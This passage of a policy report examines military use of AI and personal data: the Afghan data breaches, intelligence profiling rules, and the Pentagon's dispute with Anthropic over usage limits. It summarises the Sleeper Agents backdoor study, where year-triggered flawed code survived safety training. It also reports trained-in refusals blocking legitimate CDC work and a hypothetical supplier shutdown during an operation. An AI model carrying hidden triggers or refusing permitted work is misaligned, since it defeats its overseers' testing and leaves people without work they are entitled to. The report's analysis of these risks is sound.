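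Training a language model on the files would be much harder to reconcile with these rights. Nobody can look up everything a model has learned about Hall. Questioning it might produce an answer that blames her for the crash, but a harmless answer wouldn't prove that it had retained nothing. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so privacy law may apply to the model as well as to its training data. The surest way to remove the error is to retrain the model without the faulty report. If 1% of the brigade won a correction each year, the brigade would have to retrain the model 40 times, or about once every nine days. It could batch the corrections and retrain twice a year, but then Hall might wait six months for hers.

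### The Afghan data breaches

Although AI did not cause the MoD's Afghan data breaches, the two best-known cases are unusually good evidence of how a privacy failure can harm a defence ministry and the people who trusted it. Those cases involved emails and a spreadsheet.

On 20 September 2021, weeks after the Taliban took Kabul, the ministry emailed a list of Afghans eligible for evacuation with their addresses in the "To" field, visible to every recipient. The email exposed 245 people, according to National Technology's *ICO fines Ministry of Defence for Afghan evacuation data breach*. Profile pictures of 55 of them were visible, and one person replied to the whole list with their location. In 2023 the ICO fined the ministry £350,000, which shows that ordinary privacy law applied to the evacuation work. The ICO had started at £1 million, reduced this to £700,000 in view of the ministry's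 response and the difficult circumstances, and then halved it under its policy for public bodies.

The larger breach came on 22 February 2022, when an official emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the ministry. The sender thought it covered about 150 applicants, but hidden rows contained many more, according to Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak*. The file had 33,345 lines with details of 18,700 applicants and some of their relatives, according to the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025). The ministry discovered the breach only in August 2023, after someone posted details of ten people on Facebook. The High Court then issued a super-injunction, which barred the media from reporting the breach or the order itself until July 2025.

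The government secretly set up a resettlement route for the people whom the breach had put at the highest risk. In July 2025 the ministry expected to bring 7,355 people to Britain through this route at a cost of about £850 million. The National Audit Office did not receive enough evidence to be confident in that figure, partly because the ministry had not recorded the costs separately. The ministry said it had to avoid doing so to comply with the super-injunction. Its estimates are also not quite consistent, since 7,355 people at £128,000 each would cost £941 million.

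By early 2026 the ministry had reduced the number of people to 4,926, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026), mainly because many of the others turned out to qualify under the main scheme. At the same cost per person, the total would be about £631 million. Compensation could add to this, as about 1,000 victims have begun legal action, according to *UK Defence Committee blames MoD for leak of 25,000 afghans' data* (Hasrat, 2026).

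The harm to Afghans is harder to establish. The *Rimmer Policy Review*, which the ministry commissioned from Paul Rimmer, found no evidence that the Taliban were actively using the dataset. It concluded that the leak was unlikely to change an individual's exposure substantially, because much other information was already available. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026), however, describes a study in which affected Afghans reported deaths, torture and harassment. It is hard to separate the leak's effect in these accounts from the danger people already faced for having worked with British forces. But a lack of evidence from a country under Taliban rule is weak reassurance. The fear and years in hiding were also harms, whether or not the Taliban used the file.

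The ICO fined the ministry for the emails but did not formally investigate the much larger spreadsheet breach. The ICO's *Explaining our approach to the MoD data breach* (2025) argues that an investigation would have added little because the ministry had responded thoroughly and the lessons about hidden data were familiar. It adds that much of the material was classified, so an investigation would have occupied the few ICO staff with the right clearances. That last reason is worrying because it would apply to almost any serious breach of secret personal data.

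In *How Exposed?*, the legal scholar Erdos (2025) objects that the ICO kept no internal record of its decision and never gave a reasonable justification for it. Erdos also disputes the ICO's claim that the ministry reported the breach within the 72-hour deadline, because the law specifies what a notification must contain. However, the law lets organisations supply some details later, so the ministry's early warning may have been a valid start.

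Parliament's Defence Committee, in *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026), called the breach a "foreseeable systemic failure" caused by unsuitable tools, weak procedures, poor training and a poor culture of data protection, according to Markson (2026), in *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*. The record of the unit handling Afghan applications supports this finding. The unit had 49 breaches between 2021 and 2025, seven of them serious enough to report to the ICO, and Rahmati (2026), in *Personal Data of Afghan Allies to Britain Leaked for 50th Time*, reported another in August 2026. The ministry introduced a dedicated casework system in May 2022, according to EIN, but by then the spreadsheet had been outside its control for three months.

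The mistake with the hidden rows could happen again with a chat assistant, because software that reads a spreadsheet normally takes in hidden rows along with visible ones. An official who uploaded this file to ask about 150 people could have put all 33,345 lines into a store that colleagues could search.

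## Personal data gathered for intelligence and targeting

Unlike the Afghans on the British ministry's spreadsheet, who gave their details because they wanted its help, most people in an intelligence database never gave the agency any information and don't know they are in it. The agency may lawfully hold their phone location data, posts or fingerprints, but AI changes how much the agency can learn from this data.

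### From scattered records to a profile

Suppose a defence intelligence agency buys a file of phone locations, without names, for a district of 200,000 people. One phone is on a street with 80 residents at night and at a hospital during working hours. The hospital employs one in every 500 people in the district, so there is about an 85% chance that none of the other 79 residents works there, and the phone probably belongs to one identifiable person. The agency can then find a name by comparing the hospital's staff list with an address directory. It might also infer the person's religion from regular Friday visits to a mosque, and something about their health from a weekly hour at a psychiatrist's office.

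Analysts could always profile people from their phone data by hand. If it took four hours per phone, profiling 50,000 people would occupy more than 100 analysts for a year, so an agency would save the effort for people it already suspected. *Bytes and Battles* notes that machine learning can be used to make sense of more data than human analysts could ever get through. Software could profile all 50,000 people and rank them by how closely they resemble known fighters, before the agency had a reason to suspect any of them.

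Critics see this as a new intrusion, even though the agency has collected nothing new. Privacy used to depend partly on how much work it took to invade it. Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court wrote in 2012 that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Lawmakers let agencies hold many kinds of records when combining them took a lot of work. Now that combining them is easy, the same permissions expose far more about people, and no legislature has decided that they should. The Court accepted part of this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required police to get a warrant before obtaining a week of someone's location records from a phone company.

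The usual reply is that the law should judge how a tool is used, not the tool itself. A program used to list a government's critics could also be used to find a kidnapped aid worker. A detective who compares ten documents by hand may learn what the software would reveal, and people don't generally think the comparison makes the documents unlawful.

Banning a technique would make little sense, but judging its uses protects people only if somebody examines each one. A profile can also do harm before anyone uses it as intended, because an enemy can steal it or a later government can turn it to another purpose. A sensible rule would treat combining records about a person as a use in itself, requiring the analyst to have a reason and the system to log the action.

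### US rules on US persons

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, lets US intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about "US persons" only under procedures approved by the attorney general. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, most American companies, and groups made up mainly of citizens and permanent residents. The Pentagon's procedures are in DoD Manual 5240.01, which replaced rules first published in 1982, according to *DoD Releases Update of Manual Governing Defense Intelligence Activities* (Pellerin, 2016).

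Under the manual, an agency may intentionally collect information about a US person only if it reasonably believes that an authorised mission requires it and the information fits a listed category, such as counterintelligence or publicly available information. The agency generally has up to five years to decide whether it may keep the information permanently, or up to 25 years if it picked up the information by chance while targeting someone abroad. Staff who search unevaluated data for information about a US person must document why.

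A fact sheet from the Department of Defense (2016) lists new definitions of "collection" and "publicly available information" among the manual's main changes. Information now counts as collected when an agency receives it. Under the old rules, it counted only once an employee had received it for use, so a huge amount of unread data could have fallen outside the limits. "Publicly available" information includes anything the public can buy, so a location file sold to advertisers can qualify, even though few phone owners would consider their movements public.

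The manual's definition of collection fits data received from outside an agency better than facts inferred by the agency's own software. If a program infers from lawfully held records that someone belongs to a union, the agency has learned something sensitive without receiving any new data. The limits on keeping and sharing information about US persons should still apply to that inference, but they would take effect only after the profile had been created.

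People have little chance of enforcing these rules themselves. The executive order creates no rights that a court can enforce, and a president can change it without Congress. Oversight falls mainly to the department's own officials, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 after President Trump removed three members.

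In July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the 2016 edition of the manual with no amendments, but other changes have made the manual more important. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) established a department-wide system of records for counterintelligence investigations and collection, although a single notice can cover several databases. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. If suppliers can't set their own limits on domestic surveillance, the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, rules such as the manual's are the main limits left. A Senate committee approved a draft law on military AI in June, but Liang notes that it is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic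 proposals.

### Data the government buys

In *Carpenter*, police compelled a phone company to hand over records. Buying similar records from a data broker involves no compulsion, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to do so. The agency said it kept phone locations inside the United States separate from its other data, and that staff had received permission to search the U.S. locations five times in two and a half years.

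The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, later set common rules for such purchases. Its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) imposes extra duties when an agency expects bought data to contain a substantial volume of identifying information about US persons, or more than a trivial amount of sensitive data about them. Data can be sensitive if someone could trace it to a person "by correlating the dataset with other available information", or if it reveals a person's routine, or "pattern of life". The nameless phone file would therefore count as sensitive if the district it covered were in the United States.

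Before acquiring sensitive data, an agency must assess whether it needs the data and has legal authority to acquire it, what the privacy risks are, whether masking some details would be enough, and where the data originally came from. The head of the agency or a senior delegate must then approve the acquisition. In an emergency, the agency can complete most of these steps afterwards.

The framework is weaker on how an agency handles data after obtaining it, which is when AI would combine the data. It lists good safeguards, including written reasons and senior approval for searches or correlations meant to return information about known US persons. But an agency that decides it needs enhanced safeguards must adopt only "one or more" measures, and the list ends with "additional protective measures or training", so the framework, read literally, would let an agency choose training alone.

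Research has its own exemption if the agency notifies ODNI, has a review board or similar body oversee the work, and uses the data for nothing else. The framework does not specify whether deploying a model trained on the data counts as another use. If it doesn't, agencies could use the results of profiling research in daily operations without the usual assessment.

The framework also covers only intelligence agencies, and US Special Operations Command is not one. The command confirmed to the news site Motherboard in 2020 that it had bought access to phone location data for missions overseas. A separate Pentagon directive on publicly available information dates from 2019, and the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* lists 2020 as the year of its last change.

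It is unclear how long the framework will last. *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, from a website that tracks AI policy, describes a technical amendment of February 2025. In March 2026 ODNI's *Policies* page still listed the framework, but with a notice that intelligence policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". Congress has not settled the question either. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

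### The Dutch army's information centre

In March 2020, the Dutch army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC) to follow the effects of the Covid-19 pandemic. Over the next eight months, a total of 151 people worked there. They produced 87 reports, which at the peak went to 94 recipients, including the police and several ministries.

The early reports covered infections and intensive-care beds. The centre then began to track arson attacks on 5G masts, pressure on food banks and whether young people were obeying the rules. From June it also wrote weekly reports on disinformation, including stories about 5G and Bill Gates, and it issued a special report on a demonstration in The Hague. The newspaper NRC exposed the work in November. Soldiers had spent months watching groups such as Viruswaarheid, which opposed the Covid measures, and the Yellow Vests, according to NL Times' *Defense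 secretly data mining among Dutch since start of Covid crisis* (2020).

The army saw the work as an experiment in what it called information-driven operations and as support for civil authorities, one of its three main tasks. Such support requires a formal request and the government's approval. Officials discussed a request from the national counterterrorism coordinator for months but never completed it.

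Onderzoekscommissie LIMC's *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"), the report of an independent inquiry, concludes that the army could lawfully set up the centre but had no legal basis for what the centre did. The inquiry found that this would have been true even if the centre had handled no personal data, because the armed forces had in effect deployed themselves at home. Without a lawful task, the centre also had no basis under the GDPR for the personal data it handled, and no one had carried out the required privacy assessment. The centre's reports named 50 people a total of 104 times, among them politicians, researchers and others in the public debate, and sometimes included political views taken from news stories.

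The inquiry found no sign that staff searched for particular individuals or kept profiles of them. This is compatible with NRC's account, because soldiers can monitor a movement without keeping a file on each member. But nobody had preserved data from the centre's media-monitoring tool, so the inquiry could only estimate that the processing was limited in scale.

The tool is the part of the case most relevant to AI. One analyst chose the sources and typed in search terms. The tool then processed news stories and comments from organisations' Facebook pages, and returned word clouds and scores for how positive or negative the comments were. The analyst never saw the underlying personal data, and after talking to the ministry's privacy staff, the centre wrongly believed that it was processing none. The defence ministry's internal privacy supervisor, the Functionaris voor Gegevensbescherming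 Defensie (2021), had concluded that the personal data came in as "by-catch". An AI assistant that summarises public opinion could easily give the same impression that no personal data is being processed.

Lawyers had warned of serious problems, but army leaders gave the warnings too little weight, and the minister heard about them late. The minister stopped the work on 27 November 2020, after the NRC article, and apologised in parliament the following May. The inquiry's first lesson was that the armed forces must never deploy themselves. The inquiry also accepted that existing law left soldiers too little room to train for work with information, and suggested temporary postings to the military intelligence service, which has its own legal powers.

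### What Dutch law may allow next

The Dutch government sent a Defence Readiness Bill to the lower house on 23 June 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Koninklijke boodschap*, 2026). The bill would let the armed forces gather knowledge of the places where they may operate, including "relevant trends and developments" in society (Tweede Kamer, *Regels over de gereedstelling van de krijgsmacht (Wet op de defensiegereedheid)*, 2026). On 3 December, an MP was still asking about its effects on an airbase (Van Lanschot, *De gevolgen van de Wet op de defensiegereedheid voor Volkel en Reek*, 2026).

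This data gathering could not normally target specific people. A commander preparing an operation could make exceptions on the minister's instructions, for example when someone was seriously suspected of endangering the force. The commander could also begin before asking for approval, but would have to stop if the minister refused or had not approved within seven days.

The bill has a useful test for bulk datasets, which it defines as data on large numbers of people, most of them irrelevant to the work. The minister would have to approve each dataset, and could approve only those that intrude on privacy to a limited extent. Relevant factors include whether the data can be linked to one person, reveals someone's contacts or shows locations. People who use the data could not be the ones who assess the intrusion. The phone file from the hospital district would probably fail the test. However,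 a dataset could pass the test on its own and become intrusive only when software joins it to another, so the assessors would need to know what other data the force holds.

Personal data could be kept for two years, with at most two extensions of two years each, for a maximum of six years. The Raad van State (2026), the council that advises the government on bills, had asked for a maximum period, good supervision and careful coordination with military intelligence.

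Some of what the LIMC did might be lawful under this bill, including studying disinformation that could affect a unit's safety. The ministry could also pass personal data to the police and mayors for their legal duties. A resident could ask whether the army had processed her data in training, and would normally get an answer within three months. That right does not apply when the army gathers knowledge about an area where the force may operate. She could still complain to the privacy regulator about such processing, but she might never learn that it had happened.

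Hubert (2026) writes in *De nieuwe AIVD/MIVD wet* that a separate draft law would give the Dutch intelligence services more powers with much less oversight. Hubert, a former member of the board that reviews the services' requests to use their most intrusive powers, thinks the draft falls far short of what the European Court of Human Rights requires.

### People abroad and under occupation

American rules protect foreigners abroad much less. If the phone file came from Kabul, the ODNI framework would not treat it as sensitive, because its definitions cover US persons and people in the United States. One general principle is broader and forbids agencies to use bought data to disadvantage "persons" on grounds such as ethnicity or religion.

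The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects everyone from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. The United States has long argued that the treaty doesn't bind it outside its own territory, but in 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the treaty applied to Israel's conduct in the occupied Palestinian territory.

European human rights law can protect people outside the country that is monitoring them. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights allowed two people living abroad to complain about British interception because the interference with their privacy took place in Britain, where the agencies searched the messages. By the same reasoning, a European army that collects data on a mission abroad and profiles people at a headquarters in its own country may have to respect those people's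 privacy rights. The Court allows bulk interception but requires independent authorisation and safeguards at each stage.

The law of war has no general code on personal data, but several of its older rules apply. The Fourth Geneva Convention requires an occupying force to respect people's persons, honour and family rights, but allows security measures that the war makes necessary. It also forbids coercing people to obtain information. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an occupier must respect local law, which may include privacy rules, unless absolutely prevented. Scanning faces at a checkpoint to find a bomber could therefore be a lawful security measure, but using the same records to blackmail a resident into informing would be unlawful.

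Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Israeli checkpoints in Hebron used a facial recognition system called Red Wolf, which added Palestinians' faces to a database without their consent. Consent is rarely a realistic requirement in an occupation, so whether such a system is justified depends more on whether the security need is real, how many people it registers and what else the occupying force does with the records. The same criteria apply to the Palestinian phone calls that Israeli intelligence reportedly stored in a commercial cloud.

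A profile built from personal data is weak grounds for an attack. A phone that is at a commander's house every morning may belong to a deputy or a cook, so the pattern is a reason to investigate further but doesn't make the phone's owner a lawful target.

### The biometric records left in Afghanistan

During the war in Afghanistan, US and allied forces took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from large numbers of Afghans. They could use the records to match a fingerprint on a bomb to a man at a checkpoint, or to stop an insurgent from joining the police. The United States also paid for Afghan government databases. When the Taliban took over in August 2021, they captured some of the hand-held scanners, as The Intercept reported at the time.

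One of the databases held the pay records of the Afghan army and police. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori described it in MIT Technology Review that month. Officials created it in 2016 to stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers who didn't exist, and it contained about half a million records. Each record had at least 40 fields, including the names of relatives and of the two elders who had vouched for the recruit, and an identifier linked it to a biometric file. Records stayed in the database after people left the service, and a person who had worked on the system knew of no policy for deleting them, even in an emergency.

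Deleting the records of people who had left would have reduced the danger with little harm to the system's original purpose. Suppose 300,000 people were serving at any time and 40,000 left each year. After five years, two-fifths of the system's 500,000 records would belong to people who no longer drew pay. Investigating old fraud might justify keeping their names and payment histories for a while, but would hardly justify keeping their uncles' names. Deletion would not have helped those still serving in August 2021. They needed a plan for wiping the system, or a design that kept relatives' names and biometric files somewhere the Taliban couldn't reach.

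It is uncertain how much the Taliban have used the records. A Pentagon spokesman told MIT Technology Review that the United States had taken prudent steps and that the data was not at risk of misuse. Human Rights Watch reported in March 2022 that the Taliban controlled several biometric systems, and one former commander said they had taken his fingerprints and scanned his irises while holding him. His account is evidence that the Taliban were using biometrics, but it doesn't show that they had matched him to a captured file. The records remain a danger for as long as they exist because people can't change their irises.

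The New York Times reported in December 2022 that German security researchers had bought one of the scanners on eBay for $68. Its memory card held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq, and it was last used near Kandahar in 2012. A scanner needs a local copy of its watch list to work where there is no signal, but encrypting the data and deleting it automatically after a few weeks offline would have protected those people without hindering patrols much.

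### What the affected people can do

| | US purchases of phone data | The Dutch centre | Biometrics in Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intelligence and operations, mainly abroad | To brief the army and civil authorities, and to practise using information | To identify insurgents, vet recruits and prevent pay fraud |
| Legal basis | An executive order and internal procedures, with no warrant in the agencies' view | None for its activities | Wartime security powers and the Afghan government's own authority |
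| Oversight body | Agency officials, inspectors general and Congress | The ministry's privacy officer, the national regulator and parliament | US and Afghan officials, with no effective independent body for the people enrolled |
| Remedy | A request for one's records, which the agency may refuse, or a lawsuit that few people could support with proof | A halt, an apology, a public inquiry and the right to complain | Evacuation for some, but no way to recover or erase captured records |

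The Dutch centre seems to have gathered the least sensitive data of the three, but its case led to the fullest public investigation. The people in its reports lived in a country where the GDPR applied, a newspaper could expose the work and parliament could demand answers. The Afghans faced far greater danger but had almost nobody to complain to, and after August 2021 even a successful complaint could not have brought the records back. For people in their position, most of the protection has to come from the force itself collecting less data and deleting it sooner.

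## What AI suppliers may see, keep and refuse

Private companies make the models on GenAI.mil and run many of the computers behind military AI, so protecting military data depends partly on contracts. When a military force deletes a record, the person described in it is still exposed if the company that runs the force's software has kept a copy.

A supplier may have three separate powers over a military customer. It may be able to read what users type and upload and the model's output (access), keep that material afterwards and perhaps train later models on it (retention), and rule out certain uses (restriction). A supplier may forbid a use in its contract without seeing any of this material, or keep every prompt while permitting every use.

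A company can restrict use of its AI model through a usage policy, but the policy is a promise by the customer and works only if the customer keeps it or the company can detect violations. The company can also train the model to refuse certain requests, and that training stays with the model wherever it runs. It can block requests with a separate filter or close the customer's account only if it controls the machines running the model.

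### How hosting changes each power

When a planner asks a chat assistant to summarise 30 reports about a fuel depot, where the model runs determines who else can read the request and who can block it.

| Where the model runs | Access | Retention | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own cloud | The supplier's machines process every prompt, and its staff may read some if the terms allow | The supplier can keep copies, so the limit is contractual | The supplier can filter requests or close the account within minutes |
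| A government cloud run by a contractor | The host's support staff may have access, while the model's maker may have none | Logs normally stay inside the government's part of the cloud | The host can cut off the service, but the maker may not be able to |
| An isolated military network | Outsiders see nothing unless someone exports it | The force decides | The supplier has only its contract, the refusals it trained into the model and the choice not to provide a new version |

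Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security users, is an example of how little a maker may control. After Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company can't see prompts, alter the model or shut it down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

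Outsiders can still get into a government cloud through technical support. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Americans with clearances, known as "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to recognise harmful ones. Microsoft stopped the practice for Pentagon systems within days of the report.

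### Terms on training, retention and audit

When OpenAI and Google announced their GenAI.mil services, both promised not to train their public models on the department's data. That prevents a planner's question from appearing in a public user's chat. The promise doesn't rule out training a model only for government customers, which could carry information from one unit to another that has no need to know it. A contract would have to address that risk separately.

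A promise not to train on data also doesn't limit how long a company keeps it. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Microsoft let them keep prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse, with exceptions for approved customers. Courts can override such limits, as in May 2025, when a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Keeping the logs on government machines reduces the risk that a supplier will retain them, whether under its own terms or a court order.

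The Pentagon's long-standing contract clause for cloud services forbids a contractor to access, use or disclose government data unless the contract specifically authorises it. The government may inspect the data and the facilities that hold it, and question the contractor's staff. Contractors may use information about how the service runs only to manage that service.

The clause protects only data held under contracts that include it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using a type of agreement that is generally exempt from federal purchasing rules. Such agreements do not always include the usual protections, so officials have to decide which protections to negotiate, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

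Officials at all five agencies GAO reviewed had trouble settling who owns the data and intellectual property in AI purchases. The US disaster agency, FEMA, couldn't share a model's damage assessments with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract. Officials working on Maven held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff, and still wanted more training.

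Some of the officials told GAO that the government should prioritize owning its data over acquiring algorithms. In targeting, for example, analysts might spend a year correcting a model that confuses fuel tankers with rocket launchers. Those corrections are valuable training data, and a force that can't give them to a competing supplier may have to stay with the original supplier, whatever terms it sets next.

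In April 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to include contract terms on government data, privacy and dependence on a single vendor. The guidance also bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. But it exempts national security systems, so the Pentagon has to secure equivalent terms for its most sensitive tools itself.

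### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

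In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two refusals by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that law and military policy already covered both concerns, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. It also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals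 Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude it as a security danger. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

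The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace Claude. Contract talks continued. Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March, and the next day Emil Michael, the official handling the talks, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

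According to a brief by Anthropic (2026), the company sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. The California court dealt with a defence procurement law first enacted in 2011, and the federal appeals court in Washington dealt with a supply-chain security law of 2018.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The 2011 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms did not amount to such a risk. The Pentagon could still buy from other suppliers.

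Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and said the real danger was a "poisoned" new version. This worry has some technical basis. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, but tests can miss a hidden trigger. But this risk applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

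The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result. In April it declined to suspend the label while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, as quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

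The judges split partly because the laws are worded differently. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, so the government doesn't have to show that the supplier is an adversary. But the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, which the wording can't explain. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed with her colleagues about whether Anthropic met even the 2018 definition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

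The September ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon information systems, including those that contractors run on the Pentagon's behalf. It does not revive Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in statute. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers had also told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

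### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. It said this restriction refers to the rules in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

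OpenAI also kept some technical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and cleared OpenAI staff involved. Amodei dismissed such a safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. But a company that runs the filter can block a request, while Anthropic could do this on Pentagon systems only through refusals trained into the model beforehand. OpenAI accepted looser contractual limits than Anthropic wanted, but it may have more practical power to enforce them.

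xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work without comparable published limits. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified agreement describes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight as unintended uses, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. If so, the contract records Google's position without giving it much power to act on it. None of these companies has published its whole contract, so outsiders can't be sure how the terms compare.

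### Who should decide which uses are acceptable

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and commanders answer under the law of war for the attacks they order. A company answers mainly to its owners and rarely knows the facts of an operation. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, planners would need to know which tool would help with which task, and a lawful mission might fail because two lists conflicted. Thayer (2026) objects to this kind of uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, when a supplier of an essential tool reserves control over lawful military uses.

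Vague limits make the problem worse. A limit on "mass surveillance" might or might not cover searching the records of 10,000 phones that were near a base before an attack. At the appeals court hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

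The first argument for letting AI makers refuse some uses is that they know their own products. A company that has seen its model fail in testing can reasonably decline to sell it for a task where one failure kills someone. Limiting use to what is lawful is also a weak safeguard when the law is out of date, as it arguably is on agencies buying phone location data without a warrant. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policies, as a presidential memorandum in June directed it to do with Directive 3000.09. If a company declines to sell, the government can still buy elsewhere or build its own model.

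These two reasons for refusing have different weaknesses. The Pentagon can test for itself whether a model is fit for a task, since that is a factual question, and the answer may change with the next version. An AI company has no special authority on the political question of whether surveillance law is adequate, and Congress is the right body to answer it for the country. Until Congress does, a company can still decide what it will take part in, and the Pentagon can decide that a supplier with such limits is no use to it.

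Suppose a force uses a model in a supplier's cloud to translate intercepted radio messages and choose routes for ambulances. The supplier reads a news report that the force has let the model select drone targets without human approval, which the contract forbids, and closes the force's account. The ambulance crews can no longer get routes from the model, but the drones may continue to use the target list they already have.

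This case strongly favours the government's principle. The supplier acted on a partial account, and wounded people suffered as a result. The maker's principle doesn't justify the shutdown either, because a force can plan around a use declined in advance but not around a service withdrawn during an operation. If the supplier instead found that the model was mistaking ambulances for troop carriers, it would have a duty to warn the force immediately. The commander, who knows what else depends on the model, should normally decide whether to stop using it.

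A contract can cover both situations with a duty to report faults, a notice period for ending the service and help moving to another supplier. Anthropic had repeatedly offered such help, and Hegseth's order allowed for a transition. A military force can protect itself further by keeping a second model ready or running the first on its own network.

Exceptions are harder to arrange. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander with thirty seconds before a launcher fires has no time for that call. By his account, a provision meant to make the policy more flexible would have given the company a part in urgent decisions. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy. Even so, the two sides would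 do better to agree on exceptions beforehand.

A refusal trained into the model can also interrupt an operation, without anyone at the company deciding to intervene. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the model had not been set up for the agency's legitimate work. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. Such refusals are tolerable in an office but could be dangerous in combat, so suppliers should disclose the refusals they have trained into a model, and forces should test for others before relying on it.

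### Microsoft and the Israeli military

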